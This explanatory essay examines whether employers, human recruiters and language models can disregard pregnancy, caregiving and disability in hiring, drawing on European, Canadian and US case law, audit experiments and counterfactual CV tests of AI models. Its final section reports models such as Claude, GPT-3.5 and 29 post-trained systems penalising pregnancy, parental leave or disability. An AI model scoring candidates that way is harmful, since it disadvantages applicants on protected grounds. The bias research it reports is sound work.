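In 1990 the European Court of Justice considered a different defence, that hiring a pregnant woman would cost too much. Elisabeth Dekker had applied to be an instructor at a Dutch youth training centre and told the selection panel she was pregnant. According to Inclusive Employers, the centre thought she was the best candidate but said it could not afford to pay for both her maternity leave and a replacement. It had no objection to employing women. The court ruled in *Dekker v Stichting Vormingscentrum Voor Jong Volwassenen* that an employer breaches the principle of equal treatment if it refuses a suitable candidate because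 of what her pregnancy may cost. The case summary *Case C-177/88 Dekker* explains that only women can be refused a job because of pregnancy, so the refusal is direct sex discrimination and financial loss cannot justify it.

The ruling means that an employer cannot disregard pregnancy itself but count the expected absence against a pregnant applicant. An employer whose model lowers her score because it forecasts her leave is in much the same position as the training centre.

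Canadian law lists family status as a ground of its own, and courts there disagree about how much of family life it covers. Fiona Johnstone, a border officer at Toronto's airport, worked rotating shifts with irregular start times and could not find childcare to match them. Her employer offered fixed shifts only if she went part-time. In 2014 the Federal Court of Appeal ruled in her favour and set out what a parent in her position has to show:

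1. The child is under her care and supervision.
2. The duty at stake is part of her legal responsibility for the child, not a personal choice.
3. She has made reasonable efforts to find another solution, and none is reasonably accessible.
4. The workplace rule interferes with the duty in a way that is more than trivial.

In 2023, British Columbia's Court of Appeal used a different test in a case between Gibraltar Mines and Lisa Harvey, who had asked for different shifts to arrange childcare. An employee in the province must show a serious interference with a substantial parental or other family duty. Harvey now had a child, but her working conditions had not changed, and the court rejected the mine's argument that she also had to show that it had changed them.

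The tests can lead to different results for someone who looks after an elderly parent. The federal test refers to a child and a legal responsibility, which most people do not have for their parents, whereas "other family duty" can cover a parent's care more easily. A yes-or-no carer field would not be enough to apply either test. A developer would need to know each person's duties, how serious they are and, under the federal test, what else the person has tried. These cases concern adjustments to working hours. An employer that rejected applicants simply for having children could not defend itself by showing that they had not looked for childcare.

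### Limits on questions

The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 restricts what employers may ask, and the restriction changes as hiring proceeds:

| Stage | What the employer may ask about health |
|---|---|
| Before a job offer | Whether the applicant can do particular tasks, but not whether she has a disability or how severe it is |
| After an offer, before work starts | Medical questions and examinations, if everyone entering that kind of job faces them |
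| During employment | Medical questions that are job-related and consistent with business necessity |

Holding the medical examination after the job offer makes the employer judge an applicant's skills before it learns about her health. It also makes a forbidden reason easier to detect, because an applicant who loses the offer straight after the examination has good reason to suspect that her health was the cause.

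A scoring model weakens both protections. It can pick up signs of illness from a CV gap or a change of career before any offer, and the applicant receives an ordinary rejection. The employer can also argue that it asked no medical question. That argument would not make the rejection lawful, since the Act separately forbids employers from rejecting qualified people because of a disability, but the applicant would have much less evidence.

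### Duties to take notice

Other laws require an employer to act on what it knows. The US Pregnancy Discrimination Act of 1978 forbids employers to dismiss women for being pregnant. But courts do not generally read it as requiring changes to a pregnant employee's work unless the employer makes such changes for other people in a similar position, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pregnancy and Labor*. An employer could therefore comply by giving a pregnant warehouse worker the same lifting and breaks as her colleagues.

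The same employer could be violating the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act, in force since June 2023. *Pregnant Worker Fairness* (2023), the Act's text in the U.S. Code, applies to employers with at least 15 employees and covers applicants as well as staff. Employers must reasonably accommodate a "known limitation", meaning a condition related to pregnancy or childbirth that the employee or her representative has communicated to the employer. An employer can refuse only if the accommodation would cause it undue hardship.

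The Act also forbids an employer to deny someone an opportunity because she will need an accommodation, or to penalise her for requesting or using one. Suppose an employee packs 50 parcels an hour in an eight-hour shift, and her employer agrees to an extra hour of breaks while she is pregnant. Her output falls from 400 parcels a shift to 350. If a model ranks staff for promotion by parcels per shift, her score falls by an eighth because she used her accommodation. Counting parcels per hour worked would fix this. If the accommodation is lighter work, there is no such simple correction, and whoever calculates the score has to know about the accommodation to allow for it.

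The duty begins only when the employee tells her employer, so it does not protect an applicant whose pregnancy a model has guessed. The ban on pregnancy discrimination still covers her, but she has to find out that she was discriminated against.

Federal enforcement has continued under the Trump administration. HR Brew's *Pregnancy-related discrimination is one Biden-era priority the EEOC hasn’t pivoted from* (2026) describes the Act as a rare case of continuity at the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US employment discrimination law. The agency filed ten pregnancy-related lawsuits in fiscal year 2025, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026). But its chair, Andrea Lucas, thinks its rules under the Act go too far by covering female biology and reproduction in general. A federal judge in Louisiana removed elective abortion from those rules in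 May 2025, according to Venable's *Axing Abortion Accommodations* (2025).

### When someone cannot do the job

Each of these laws must address people who cannot do the work. In the Phillips case, the Supreme Court left open an exception for employers if family obligations were "demonstrably more relevant to job performance for a woman than for a man", since the difference might then count as a bona fide occupational qualification. A model fitted to attendance records produces this kind of evidence when it shows that childcare affects mothers' attendance but not fathers'.

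Justice Thurgood Marshall objected that such a difference should not be enough, even if it held for the vast majority of mothers. He wrote that an employer could set minimum performance standards for everyone and require both mothers and fathers to arrange care for their children. On his view, an employer may judge a person by her own performance, but not by how people like her usually perform. The Court sent the case back for more evidence without settling the point. In 1991 it read the exception narrowly in a case about a battery maker that barred fertile women from jobs involving lead.

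Rejecting a pregnant applicant can be sex discrimination even if she temporarily cannot do the job. Ms Mahlburg, a German nurse, was pregnant when she applied for two permanent hospital posts in 1995. German law barred employers from exposing pregnant women to dangerous substances, so she could not have started the work immediately, and the employer turned her down. CMS's *Refusal to employ a pregnant woman contrary to Directive 76/207* reports that the Court of Justice found direct sex discrimination. The Pregnant Workers Fairness Act similarly treats an employee who cannot perform an essential function as qualified if the inability is temporary, she could perform the function in the near future, and the employer can reasonably accommodate her in the meantime.

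These rules matter when a developer chooses the period that a target covers. Four months of leave takes up a third of a one-year period but less than 7% of a five-year one. An employer that fills a permanent post by scoring applicants on their first year alone gives too much weight to a temporary absence, much as Ms Mahlburg's employer did.

### The Deliveroo ranking

An Italian food-delivery case most clearly tests the idea that a system can ignore a trait by having no data on it. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes how the platform allocated shifts until November 2020. Each week Deliveroo released a limited number of shifts, which riders could book from 11 a.m., 3 p.m. or 5 p.m., depending on their scores. Riders with high scores booked first and could choose from any shift, while the others took what remained.

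The score had two parts. "Participation" counted how often a rider was available at the busiest times, from 8 to 10 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays and Sundays. "Reliability" fell when a rider failed to log in within 15 minutes of the start of a booked shift. A rider could avoid this by cancelling at least 24 hours ahead, but people who fall ill can rarely give that much notice. The statistics covered the last 14 working days.

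Suppose three riders each book 14 shifts. One attends them all, another misses two by oversleeping, and the third misses two because her son is in hospital. The first has 100% attendance and the other two have 86%. If Deliveroo lets riders with at least 90% book at 11 a.m., the mother has to wait until the afternoon along with the rider who overslept.

Three local trade unions sued in December 2019, complaining that the ranking treated all missed shifts alike. Their examples of lawful reasons for missing a shift included strikes, disability and a child's illness, according to the Marco Biagi Foundation's *Italy, Order of the Court of Bologna* (2020). On 31 December 2020 the court in Bologna ruled for the unions. It found indirect discrimination because an apparently neutral rule put people who missed shifts for a protected reason at a particular disadvantage.

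Deliveroo replied that a rider could cancel until the start of a shift without harming her score. The court found that this contradicted the company's contract and website. Deliveroo also suggested that a striking rider could log in and then make no deliveries. But riders could log in only from the area where they were due to work, and the court thought that turning up for work was incompatible with striking. Under discrimination law, once the unions had presented facts that suggested discrimination, Deliveroo had to disprove it. It offered no evidence of how its algorithm worked.

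A witness revealed that Deliveroo could already prevent a rider's score from falling in two situations: an accident when the rider had consecutive shifts, and a system fault. So the company could take reasons into account and had chosen which to recognise. The court ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in a national newspaper. It also ordered the company to pay the unions €50,000, even though they had not identified any individual victim.

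Deliveroo's ranking penalised absence, and illness, children or a strike can each keep a rider at home. The ranking had no field for any of these, so it met the standard of fairness through unawareness. A counterfactual test would also have found no penalty, since there was no trait field to change. But Deliveroo could not exempt an absence without knowing the reason for it, so the missing information made the penalty unavoidable.

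A scoring system needs only a record of whether each absence is protected, not every rider's medical history. A separate office could check the reasons and supply that record, and the score would then leave out protected absences. The mother in the example would have attended 12 of 12 countable shifts. Riders would still have to tell someone about an illness or a strike, and some might prefer a lower score to telling their employer. The alternative that avoids this disclosure is to stop ranking people by attendance.

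The court based its ruling only on strikes, treating trade union activity as a form of "belief", which Italian law protects. Illness and childcare were further examples of what the ranking ignored. The law it applied also covers disability, so the court's reasoning extends naturally to many illnesses, but the law does not list childcare. In September 2025 the EU's Court of Justice filled part of that gap in another Italian case, about a mother who needed regular hours to look after her severely disabled son. It held that the ban on indirect disability discrimination protects employees who care for a disabled child, and that their employers must provide them with reasonable accommodation.

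### Whether a proxy discriminates directly

The Bologna court treated the ranking as indirect discrimination, which is how most lawyers would classify a model that uses proxies. The classification matters a great deal in European law because an employer can defend a neutral rule by showing that it is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as reliable staffing. Direct discrimination generally allows no such defence, as Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues point out in *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024).

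In *Directly Discriminatory Algorithms*, Adams-Prassl, Binns and Kelly-Lyth (2022) argue, against the consensus, that a narrow focus on indirect discrimination is legally mistaken and that some biased algorithms in common use might discriminate directly. An English case from 1990 shows how a rule can discriminate directly without naming a trait. A council let people above the state pension age, then 60 for women and 65 for men, swim free. A man of 61 had to pay while his wife, also 61, did not. The council only wanted to help people on low incomes, but the House of Lords held that it had discriminated directly by sex, because the pension age depended on sex.

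Under the Dekker ruling, refusing pregnant applicants discriminates directly against women because everyone it affects is a woman, even though most women are not pregnant at any given time. This suggests testing whether everyone a model penalises for a given field is a woman. (Pregnancy would be only a weak proxy for sex on Datta and colleagues' two-way measure, which also considers how many women are not pregnant.) Deducting points for past maternity leave meets this test for direct discrimination, but deducting points for any CV gap does not, because it also penalises men who went travelling.

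Models that combine many weak signals fall between these cases. In the extended hiring example, 94% of applicants with both a gap and a spell of part-time work were carers. If a model identified pregnant women that accurately from calendars and travel bookings, a court would have to decide whether the rule was neutral because 6% of the people it flagged were not pregnant. It would be odd to call the rule neutral, since an employer could then avoid a charge of direct discrimination by using a slightly less accurate model.

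Campbell and Smith (2022), in *Distinguishing Between Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, say that discrimination is direct when the decision maker treats someone adversely and regards the protected trait as a factor in favour of doing so. This test does not depend on how closely a proxy matches the trait. It covers an employer that keeps the gap field because it identifies carers. But a model does not regard anything as a factor, and an employer that never asks why its model penalises gaps has no view about carers either. The test would therefore make direct discrimination hard to prove against employers who avoid examining their models, which is a serious drawback for learned proxies.

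### The federal retreat from claims based on effects

US law draws a similar line between disparate treatment, which requires intent, and disparate impact. In a disparate-impact claim under Title VII, the applicant must first show that a particular practice disadvantages a protected group. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If the employer does so, the applicant can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative that does less harm.

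This has been the obvious way to challenge a model that discriminates without anyone intending it to, but it fits caring duties poorly. They are not a protected ground, so an applicant has to show a difference between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,000 applicants in the hiring example are women, and women make up 70% of the 200 carers. The model without the carer field rejects everyone with a gap, 148 women and 92 men. It accepts 70% of women and 82% of men, a ratio of 0.86. Federal guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact, so the firm could reject 80% of carers and stay above that threshold. The ratio would fall below 0.80 only if women made up more than about 80% of carers.

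Federal agencies now oppose such claims. On 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* that those guidelines are unconstitutional. It argued that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it. Its main example is New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Office considers disparate impact relevant only as evidence of likely intent. It says that an employer need only show that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose, and that the law should presume that selection procedures are job-related.

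That standard would protect nearly every accurate model, because predicting something the employer wants is already a plausible link to the job. Requiring an alternative to be equally effective would also help the employer. Averaging out the effect of caregiving makes attendance forecasts slightly less accurate, so the employer could say that this alternative is not equally effective.

Charlotte Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, rejects the opinion in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (Burrows, 2026). She replies that the law forbids only unjustified disparities and protects every group equally. She cites a trucking company that turned away women, many of whom had already done the work successfully, because of a test it could not link to the job. On the Office's reading, a plausible link might have been enough to justify the test.

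The worry about decisions by race has some force where the easiest way to avoid liability is to adjust the results, as New Haven did. It has much less force for caring duties, because the firm in the example could stop counting protected leave as failure. That would reduce the harm to women without anyone considering an applicant's sex.

The opinion did not change the statute. According to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*, it binds only the EEOC, which had asked for it. Other parts of the government have still followed it, including the federal personnel office, OPM, which removed the 1978 guidelines from its hiring regulations. The EEOC planned to rescind the guidelines effective January 2027, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the agency had sent its proposal to the White House for review. The law firm Ogletree Deakins notes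 that applicants and state agencies can still bring claims under Title VII, and that employers will lose the accepted method for proving that a test is job-related. The EEOC also planned to propose narrower rules on pregnancy accommodation in November 2026.

An applicant can therefore still sue over a model's effects, but she will probably have to find the evidence herself. She could instead allege disparate treatment, which the agencies continue to pursue, but she would have to prove intent, as borrowers must under the amended lending rules. Applicants with disabilities are better placed, because the Americans with Disabilities Act separately bans selection criteria that screen out disabled people without being job-related, and the Justice Department's opinion concerns only Title VII.

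### State rules on automated hiring

Some states have moved in the opposite direction. Ogletree Deakins reports that a growing number of jurisdictions require bias audits of automated hiring tools and apply their own disparate-impact standards, so employers that operate in several states increasingly have to treat the strictest state's rules as their minimum in practice.

California's regulations on automated decisions in employment took effect in October 2025. They apply the state's discrimination law to scoring tools, mention proxies and require employers to keep the relevant data for four years, which gives applicants data to examine. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has the effect of discriminating against protected groups in hiring or promotion, whatever the employer intended. It also forbids them to use postcodes as a proxy for those groups. In 2025,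 Illinois added family responsibilities, including personal care for a family member, to its protected grounds. A carer there may therefore be able to challenge a model's treatment of carers without first showing that it disadvantages women.

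## Whether human evaluators do ignore these traits

A model that copies recruiters' past decisions ignores caregiving, pregnancy and health only if the recruiters did. Researchers test whether evaluators ignore such a trait by giving them applications that differ only in that trait. In an *audit*, they send fictitious applications to real employers, who do not know about the study, and count the callbacks. In laboratory and vignette experiments, participants who know they are in a study rate short descriptions of invented candidates.

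### Mothers and fathers with equal CVs

Correll, Benard and Paik (2007), in *Getting a Job*, used both methods. In the laboratory, 188 paid undergraduates each assessed two applicants for a marketing job. The two applicants were of the same sex and race, and a separate group of students had rated their CVs as equally good. One applicant belonged to a parent-teacher association and had a note in the file naming two children. The students recommended hiring 47% of the mothers and 84% of the other women, and suggested starting salaries of $137,000 for the mothers and $148,000 for the other women. They offered fathers about $6,000 more than other men.

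The students also held mothers to a stricter standard. On average, they would reject a mother who came late or left early more than 3.2 days a month, compared with 3.7 days for a woman without children. A belief that mothers are late more often would not by itself explain why the students tolerated less lateness from them. A model that copied such evaluators could therefore learn to penalise mothers more than women without children who have the same attendance record.

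For the audit, Correll and colleagues sent pairs of applications to 638 employers in a north-eastern US city. Mothers received callbacks from 3.1% of employers and other women from 6.6%, while fathers did about as well as other men. If half the employers received the women's applications, that is about 10 callbacks for mothers and 21 for other women, which is enough to show a penalty but not to measure it precisely.

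### Gaps for caring and gaps for other reasons

In the hiring example, a CV gap reflected both rusty skills and caregiving. Weisshaar (2018), in *Stay at home parents face a big job market penalty*, separated their effects on human evaluators. She applied to 3,374 professional jobs in 50 US cities as fictitious parents with equal skills and experience. Some were employed, some had been laid off, and some had quit to look after their children. The last two groups had been out of work for 18 months.

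| Applicant | Mothers' callback rate | Fathers' callback rate |
|---|---|---|
| In work | 15.3% | 14.6% |
| Laid off | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| At home with children | 4.9% | 5.4% |

The penalty for being out of work after a layoff was 5.6 points for mothers and 5.8 for fathers. Giving childcare as the reason instead added another 4.8 points for mothers and 3.4 for fathers. Some of this additional penalty may be for choosing to leave a job, since the laid-off parents had no choice. In a separate survey, respondents considered both groups less capable than people in work, but considered stay-at-home parents less reliable and much less committed than the unemployed.

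In other experiments, a break for caring also hurt applicants, but no more than unemployment did. CSU Channel Islands (2022) describes an experiment by the economist Tomlin in which new mothers with a gap received about half as many replies as those who had kept working, and fared the same as unemployed applicants. D'hert, El Haj and Baert (2025), in *Couldn't Care Less?*, asked 260 recruiters in Flanders, Belgium, to rate invented candidates on scales from 0 to 10. A break for caring lowered the interview rating by about 0.8 points, while unemployment lowered it by 1.7.

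The Flemish recruiters penalised breaks to look after a parent or a sick partner about as much as breaks for childcare, and they treated men and women alike. They expected carers to be as unavailable as the unemployed, although they could not tell from the profiles whether the caring had ended. A line describing the candidate as flexible raised carers' ratings but did not significantly narrow the gap between carers and people in continuous work.

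### What recruiters expect of mothers

Another experiment by the same group at Ghent University measured recruiters' beliefs about parents. In El Haj (2025), *What explains the motherhood penalty in hiring?*, 452 Flemish recruiters each rated five candidates who varied randomly in sex, number of children and the children's ages, among other things. The recruiters were less likely to recommend mothers for an interview or a job than women without children, regardless of the number or ages of the mothers' children.

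*How Do Employers View Applicants With and Without Children?* (2025), the journal article on this experiment, tested 16 possible negative beliefs. Recruiters expected mothers to be less flexible, absent more often, more likely to take a career break and less willing to work overtime, which helps explain the lower ratings. Fathers of one or two children usually did as well as other men. Recruiters rated fathers of three lower and considered them less ambitious and less flexible, perhaps because they expected these men to do more of the childcare.

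Most of these beliefs are forecasts of attendance and availability. A model trained on attendance makes such forecasts from records, whereas the recruiters were guessing. El Haj calls their beliefs stereotypes, but the experiment did not compare them with mothers' actual absences.

### Results from 37 studies

*Fertility, Pregnancy, and Parenthood Discrimination in the Labour Market* (El Haj, Baert and colleagues, 2024) reviews 37 experimental studies published between 2000 and 2023 to see how common such penalties are. "Fertility" here means signs that someone may soon have a child. The studies contain 56 results on hiring, pay or promotion for women, and 38 of these also cover men.

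| Trait | Results | Penalty | No significant effect | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motherhood | 44 | 29 | 13 | 2 |
| Pregnancy | 7 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Women's fertility | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Fatherhood | 36 | 5 | 20 | 11 |
| Men's fertility | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These counts measure how often researchers found a penalty, not how large it was. They may also be too high, because journals are more likely to publish significant results. Paths2Include (2025) cites a meta-analysis that found a relatively small motherhood penalty in studies using written applications, and describes the European evidence as mixed.

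Human evaluators, like models, can penalise a pregnancy that they have only inferred. The few results on fertility are consistent. In a Chinese experiment, childless women of 28 received fewer callbacks than mothers of the same age, apparently because employers expected them to have a baby soon. Ghent University's *New research explains motherhood penalty in careers* (2026) mentions Flemish research in which lesbian applicants had a hiring advantage, but only at ages when women are likely to have children.

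The amount of childcare that evaluators expect an applicant to do seems to matter more than parenthood itself. In one experiment in the review, evaluators preferred mothers and fathers to applicants without children, but only when the parents were not their children's main carers.

### Illness and disability

Employers also penalise applicants who disclose a disability. In *The Disability Employment Puzzle*, Ameri, Schur and colleagues (2018) applied for 6,016 US accounting jobs. A third of the cover letters disclosed a spinal cord injury, a third disclosed Asperger's syndrome, and the rest mentioned no disability. Neither condition was likely to affect productivity in these jobs. Employers showed interest in 6.6% of the applicants who mentioned no disability and just under 5% of those who disclosed one, according to Rutgers, where several of the researchers worked.

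The difference was concentrated among experienced applicants and among private companies with fewer than 15 employees, which the Americans with Disabilities Act does not cover. Ameri and colleagues compared firms above and below the Act's size threshold and found signs that it may make employers more responsive to disabled applicants. They found no clear effect of state disability laws. The firm-size comparison is tentative evidence that a legal norm may change what evaluators do.

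Hiding an illness does not always help an applicant. For *Sick and Tell*, Blankenau, Namingit and Schwab (2017) sent employers 3,771 CVs. Applicants who explained a gap of seven months or more by an illness from which they had fully recovered received fewer callbacks than applicants who had just left a job, but more than those who left the gap unexplained. Employers who see an unexplained gap may imagine something worse than the illness.

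### The norm people endorse and the norm they follow

People may sincerely believe that a trait should not count and still let it affect their judgments. One sign of this would be if evaluators gave the trait less weight when they knew researchers were watching.

Hiring studies find penalties for disability less consistently when evaluators know they are being studied. *Disability discrimination in hiring* (Schwitter, Chatzitheochari and Liebe, 2025) reviewed 69 studies. All 14 audits that included wheelchair users found a significant penalty. Where participants knew they were in a study, the results for wheelchair users and people with other visible conditions were mixed: ten studies found no significant difference, and four found higher ratings for the disabled candidates. These studies were typically smaller than the audits, with a median of 180 participants compared with 575 vacancies,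 so they could have missed some penalties. Small samples don't easily explain the four studies that favoured disabled candidates. Those participants probably knew what the norm required and followed it because they were being observed.

For motherhood, by contrast, field experiments in the Ghent review found a penalty in 6 of 9 results and laboratory experiments in 23 of 35, almost the same proportion. Participants may not have noticed that they were marking mothers down, or may have seen nothing wrong with it. Correll and colleagues cite an interview in which a chief financial officer admitted that she regularly chose men over women with children. An employer cannot assume that its recruiters agree with the rule against penalising mothers just because it is the law.

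### Whether people can set aside a fact they know

Even evaluators who accept the rule may be unable to follow it. The closest research concerns jurors who hear evidence they are not allowed to use. The judge usually tells them to disregard it, and appeals courts accept this as a sufficient safeguard. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara, 2024) reports that jurors who hear such evidence are generally more likely to convict than jurors who do not, even when the admissible evidence is the same. The experiment that Sekine discusses suggests that judges have the same difficulty.

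Sometimes the instruction has little effect. In *The impact of misinformation presented during jury deliberation on juror memory*, a judge's warning about misinformation had no effect on mock jurors' memory errors or decisions, and a quarter of the jurors said they did not remember receiving it.

Jury instructions of all kinds tend to have small effects. *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity* cites a meta-analysis of 150 results in which the average correlation between receiving an instruction and jurors' behaviour was 0.07. If verdicts were evenly split, that would be a difference of about 7 percentage points. The New Jersey instruction, which explains the weaknesses of eyewitness memory in detail, had a larger effect and substantially reduced jurors' reliance on weak identifications. But it made jurors more sceptical in general, without making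 them better at telling weak evidence from strong.

A recruiter who reads that an applicant looks after her father is in a similar position to these jurors, because the fact bears directly on something the recruiter cares about. Some people may be able to ignore such a fact when told to, but the research shows that an employer should not rely on an instruction alone.

Withholding the fact may work better than asking evaluators to ignore it. In the Ghent experiment, women who did not mention children received hiring ratings as good as those of women who said they had none, although recruiters still suspected them of some of the same drawbacks. Hiding a trait probably works better on people than on models, because a recruiter skimming a CV will miss many weak signals that a model can combine.

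### What to compare a model with

Given these experiments, it is risky to train a model to copy employers' past decisions. A model that perfectly reproduced the callbacks in Weisshaar's study would call back laid-off mothers about twice as often as mothers who had stayed at home. It would still pass an audit that checked only whether it was as good as a human.

The model should be judged against the rule, which sets the penalty for caring responsibilities at zero, rather than against the recruiters. Suppose recruiters believe that caring lowers an applicant's chance of completing the year by 30 percentage points, when the true figure is 20. A model trained on outcomes would reduce the penalty by a third but still break the rule. If the recruiters had given caring no weight, the same model would introduce a new penalty.

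There is still a good argument for learning from recruiters, because their decisions reflect judgements that nobody has written down, such as which employment gaps matter for which jobs. An employer could keep much of this knowledge by removing signs of caring responsibilities from past applications, asking recruiters to mark them again and training the model on the new marks. It would also have to remove job dates, or recruiters could guess why an applicant had a gap.

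### Finding out what happens in one workplace

An employer can look for evidence in its own records if it has the recruiters' marks, knows which of the people it hired were carers, and knows who completed the year. It should compare carers with other employees who received the same mark. In the hiring example, where caring lowers the chance of success by 20 points, the possible results are as follows:

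| Carers' success rate, compared with others given the same mark | How recruiters treated caring |
|---|---|
| 20 points lower | Gave it no weight |
| 10 points lower | Deducted half its true effect |
| Equal | Deducted its full effect |
| Higher | Deducted more than its true effect |

Calibration, a common fairness check, tests whether people with equal scores succeed equally often. Here, recruiters who gave caring its full weight would pass, while those who ignored it would fail.

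This comparison covers only people the firm hired, so it can mislead if recruiters accepted carers only when they had some strength that the marks do not record. A randomised test is more reliable. The employer would add or remove a mention of caring at random before giving recruiters the applications, then compare the results. If the true selection rates were those of Weisshaar's laid-off and stay-at-home mothers, the employer would need about 460 applications of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few firms could manage that for one job, but detecting a difference usually takes fewer applications with marks on a scale than with yes-or-no decisions.

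The employer can learn which norm the recruiters endorse by asking them beforehand how many points an applicant should lose for caring. If they answer zero and the test finds a penalty, they are breaking a rule they accept, and hiding the information may help. If they name a deduction, they disagree with the rule itself, and their marks are unsuitable for training even if the test is too small to detect a penalty.

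## Whether language models ignore these traits

Some employers now give applications to a large language model, such as ChatGPT, which can read a CV and answer questions about it. Developers train these models in two stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of human writing. In post-training, developers adjust it using examples of good answers and people's ratings of its replies. Neither stage normally uses records of who took leave, so a language model has no direct equivalent of the attendance target in the hiring example.

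A language model could still learn to penalise these traits. The human writing it learns from includes advice to employers not to ask about pregnancy, but also many complaints about unreliable mothers. Post-training might strengthen the rule against asking, or pass on the habits of the people who write and rate the answers. Researchers usually investigate this with counterfactual tests on CVs.

### Pregnancy and parental leave in 2023

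In *Are Emily and Greg Still More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Veldanda, Grob and colleagues (2023) started with 2,484 CVs from 24 occupations and used 334 of them, from IT, teaching and construction, in their main test. They added names that suggested the applicant's sex and race. They also added to some CVs a two-year break to look after two children, or a sentence saying the applicant was pregnant.

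They then asked each model whether the CV was appropriate for a given job category. This task was sorting by occupation rather than hiring, since there was no vacancy or rival applicant and the data set already contained the right answer. A model that rejected a pregnant teacher's CV for a teaching job had therefore misclassified her occupation. But an employer might use such a question as a first filter, in which case she could miss out on an interview because of the mistake.

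Anthropic's Claude did worst. Adding the pregnancy sentence changed the share of CVs it matched correctly by 23 to 67 percentage points across the 24 occupations, and the change was statistically significant in every one. Mentioning a maternity break changed the share by 1 to 44 points. Google's Bard was the most consistent. The pregnancy sentence significantly changed its share of correct matches in only one occupation, and a maternity break did so in eight, by at most 16 points.

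OpenAI's GPT-3.5 showed no significant gap in correct matches for either trait, but the pregnancy sentence changed its answers about CVs from the wrong occupation. GPT-3.5 had rarely accepted those CVs before, so the sentence must have made it accept more of them, which is an odd error but not a penalty.

Some press reports claimed more than the study found. The Western Journal's *'Liability': Moms Face Built-in Bias from AI Resume-Screeners, Study Finds* reported that the AI programs had called maternity leave "a liability". NYU Tandon School of Engineering's announcement, *Women may pay a "MOM PENALTY" when AI is used in hiring* (2023), attributes that wording to Alpaca, a smaller open model, and not to the three commercial ones. The researchers had also asked Alpaca to complete a sentence that began by calling the CV unsuitable. The News International ran a headline saying that mothers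 "face job rejection", but no model in the study rejected anyone for a job, and Bard's answers about mothers hardly changed in most occupations.

In a University of Melbourne test that came closer to hiring, Frermann and colleagues had ChatGPT rate strong CVs for six occupations from 0 to 100, 30 times per CV. It rated men and women equally, but in every occupation it gave lower ratings to CVs with a gap for parental leave, for mothers and fathers alike. The test did not include gaps with other causes, so the ratings cannot show whether ChatGPT penalised caring or time out of work. Weisshaar's study of human employers could separate the two because it included parents who had been laid off.

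Newer models give a different answer when asked directly. In *BiasLab* (2026), all ten models tended to agree that candidates with an employment gap perform as well as others, but this doesn't establish how they would score a CV with a gap.

### Disability in 29 models

The largest experiment on these traits concerns disability. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations that cover nearly half of US employment. They generated candidates from public data on the skills, education and experience each occupation requires. They made eight versions of each candidate's CV, which differed only in a block of text stating the candidate's gender and race (Black or White) and whether they reported a disability.

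Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates with different qualifications, whose CVs appeared in random order. The researchers used a logistic regression to separate the weight of each trait from the weight of the qualifications.

On average, the 20 post-trained models chose disabled candidates about 6% less often than otherwise identical candidates. If two candidates were equally qualified and one was disabled, the disabled candidate would be chosen about 48 times in 100. The penalty is about as large as the effect of six months of education. Some models favoured disabled candidates, however. All 20 favoured women, by 13% on average, and all but two favoured Black candidates, by 8% on average.

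Wang and colleagues compared ten of these models with their pre-trained versions. Post-training increased the disability penalty by 152%, the advantage for women by 396% and the advantage for Black candidates by 413%. The table shows these changes as approximate differences in how often a model chose each group, alongside the researchers' figures for human employers.

| Group | Models before post-training | Same models after it | Human employers |
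|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with White | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with others | −3% | −8% | −41% |

Post-training multiplied the disability penalty by 2.5 (a 152% increase), but it multiplied the weights on education, experience and other qualifications by between 3.4 and 4.5. The penalty therefore shrank when measured in months of education. All these increases started from a low base, because the pre-trained models barely responded to anything in the CVs. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew faster than the weights on qualifications, so those traits came to matter more both in absolute terms and relative to qualifications.

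The models penalised disability much less than human employers did in a review of 169 field experiments in several countries. The comparison is rough, because the employers decided whether to reply to an applicant, while the models had to pick one of two. The experiments on employers also usually named a condition, whereas the CVs shown to the models only reported "a disability". But the difference is too large to dismiss on those grounds. Even the 26% penalty in the US accounting study by Ameri and colleagues is several times the models' average.

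When a CV listed no work experience, post-training added a further penalty of about 7% for disabled candidates and slightly smaller ones for women and Black candidates. Human employers also tend to assume the worst about disadvantaged groups when they lack information. The penalty matters for people who have been ill for years, because they are more likely than most to have little work to list.

### Why post-training might treat disability differently

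Wang and colleagues suggest that the cause is the mix of examples in the training data. They classified 110,295 examples from the safety portion of the post-training data for Olmo 3, the only model family in their study whose training data is fully open. Disability came up in 4.6% of the examples, compared with 5.8% for gender and 5.1% for race. The difference was larger among examples that argued for a group's equality, where disability came up 34% less often than gender and 40% less often than race.

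Each trait also changed the models' internal calculations. In the final layer of the larger Olmo model, post-training shifted the effect of being a woman or being Black towards selection, and shifted the effect of being disabled slightly away from it.

This explanation is plausible but untested. The direct test would be to add examples about disability and retrain a model, which the researchers did not do. Olmo 3 may also be atypical, because its smaller version had the largest disability effect of any model in the study.

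Another proposed explanation is that the rules themselves differ. Rules about race and gender mostly require employers to treat people identically, and a model can follow such a rule by ignoring the trait. Disability law also requires accommodation, so much of what people write about disability at work concerns adjustments and their cost. A model could learn from this material that a disabled employee is more expensive.

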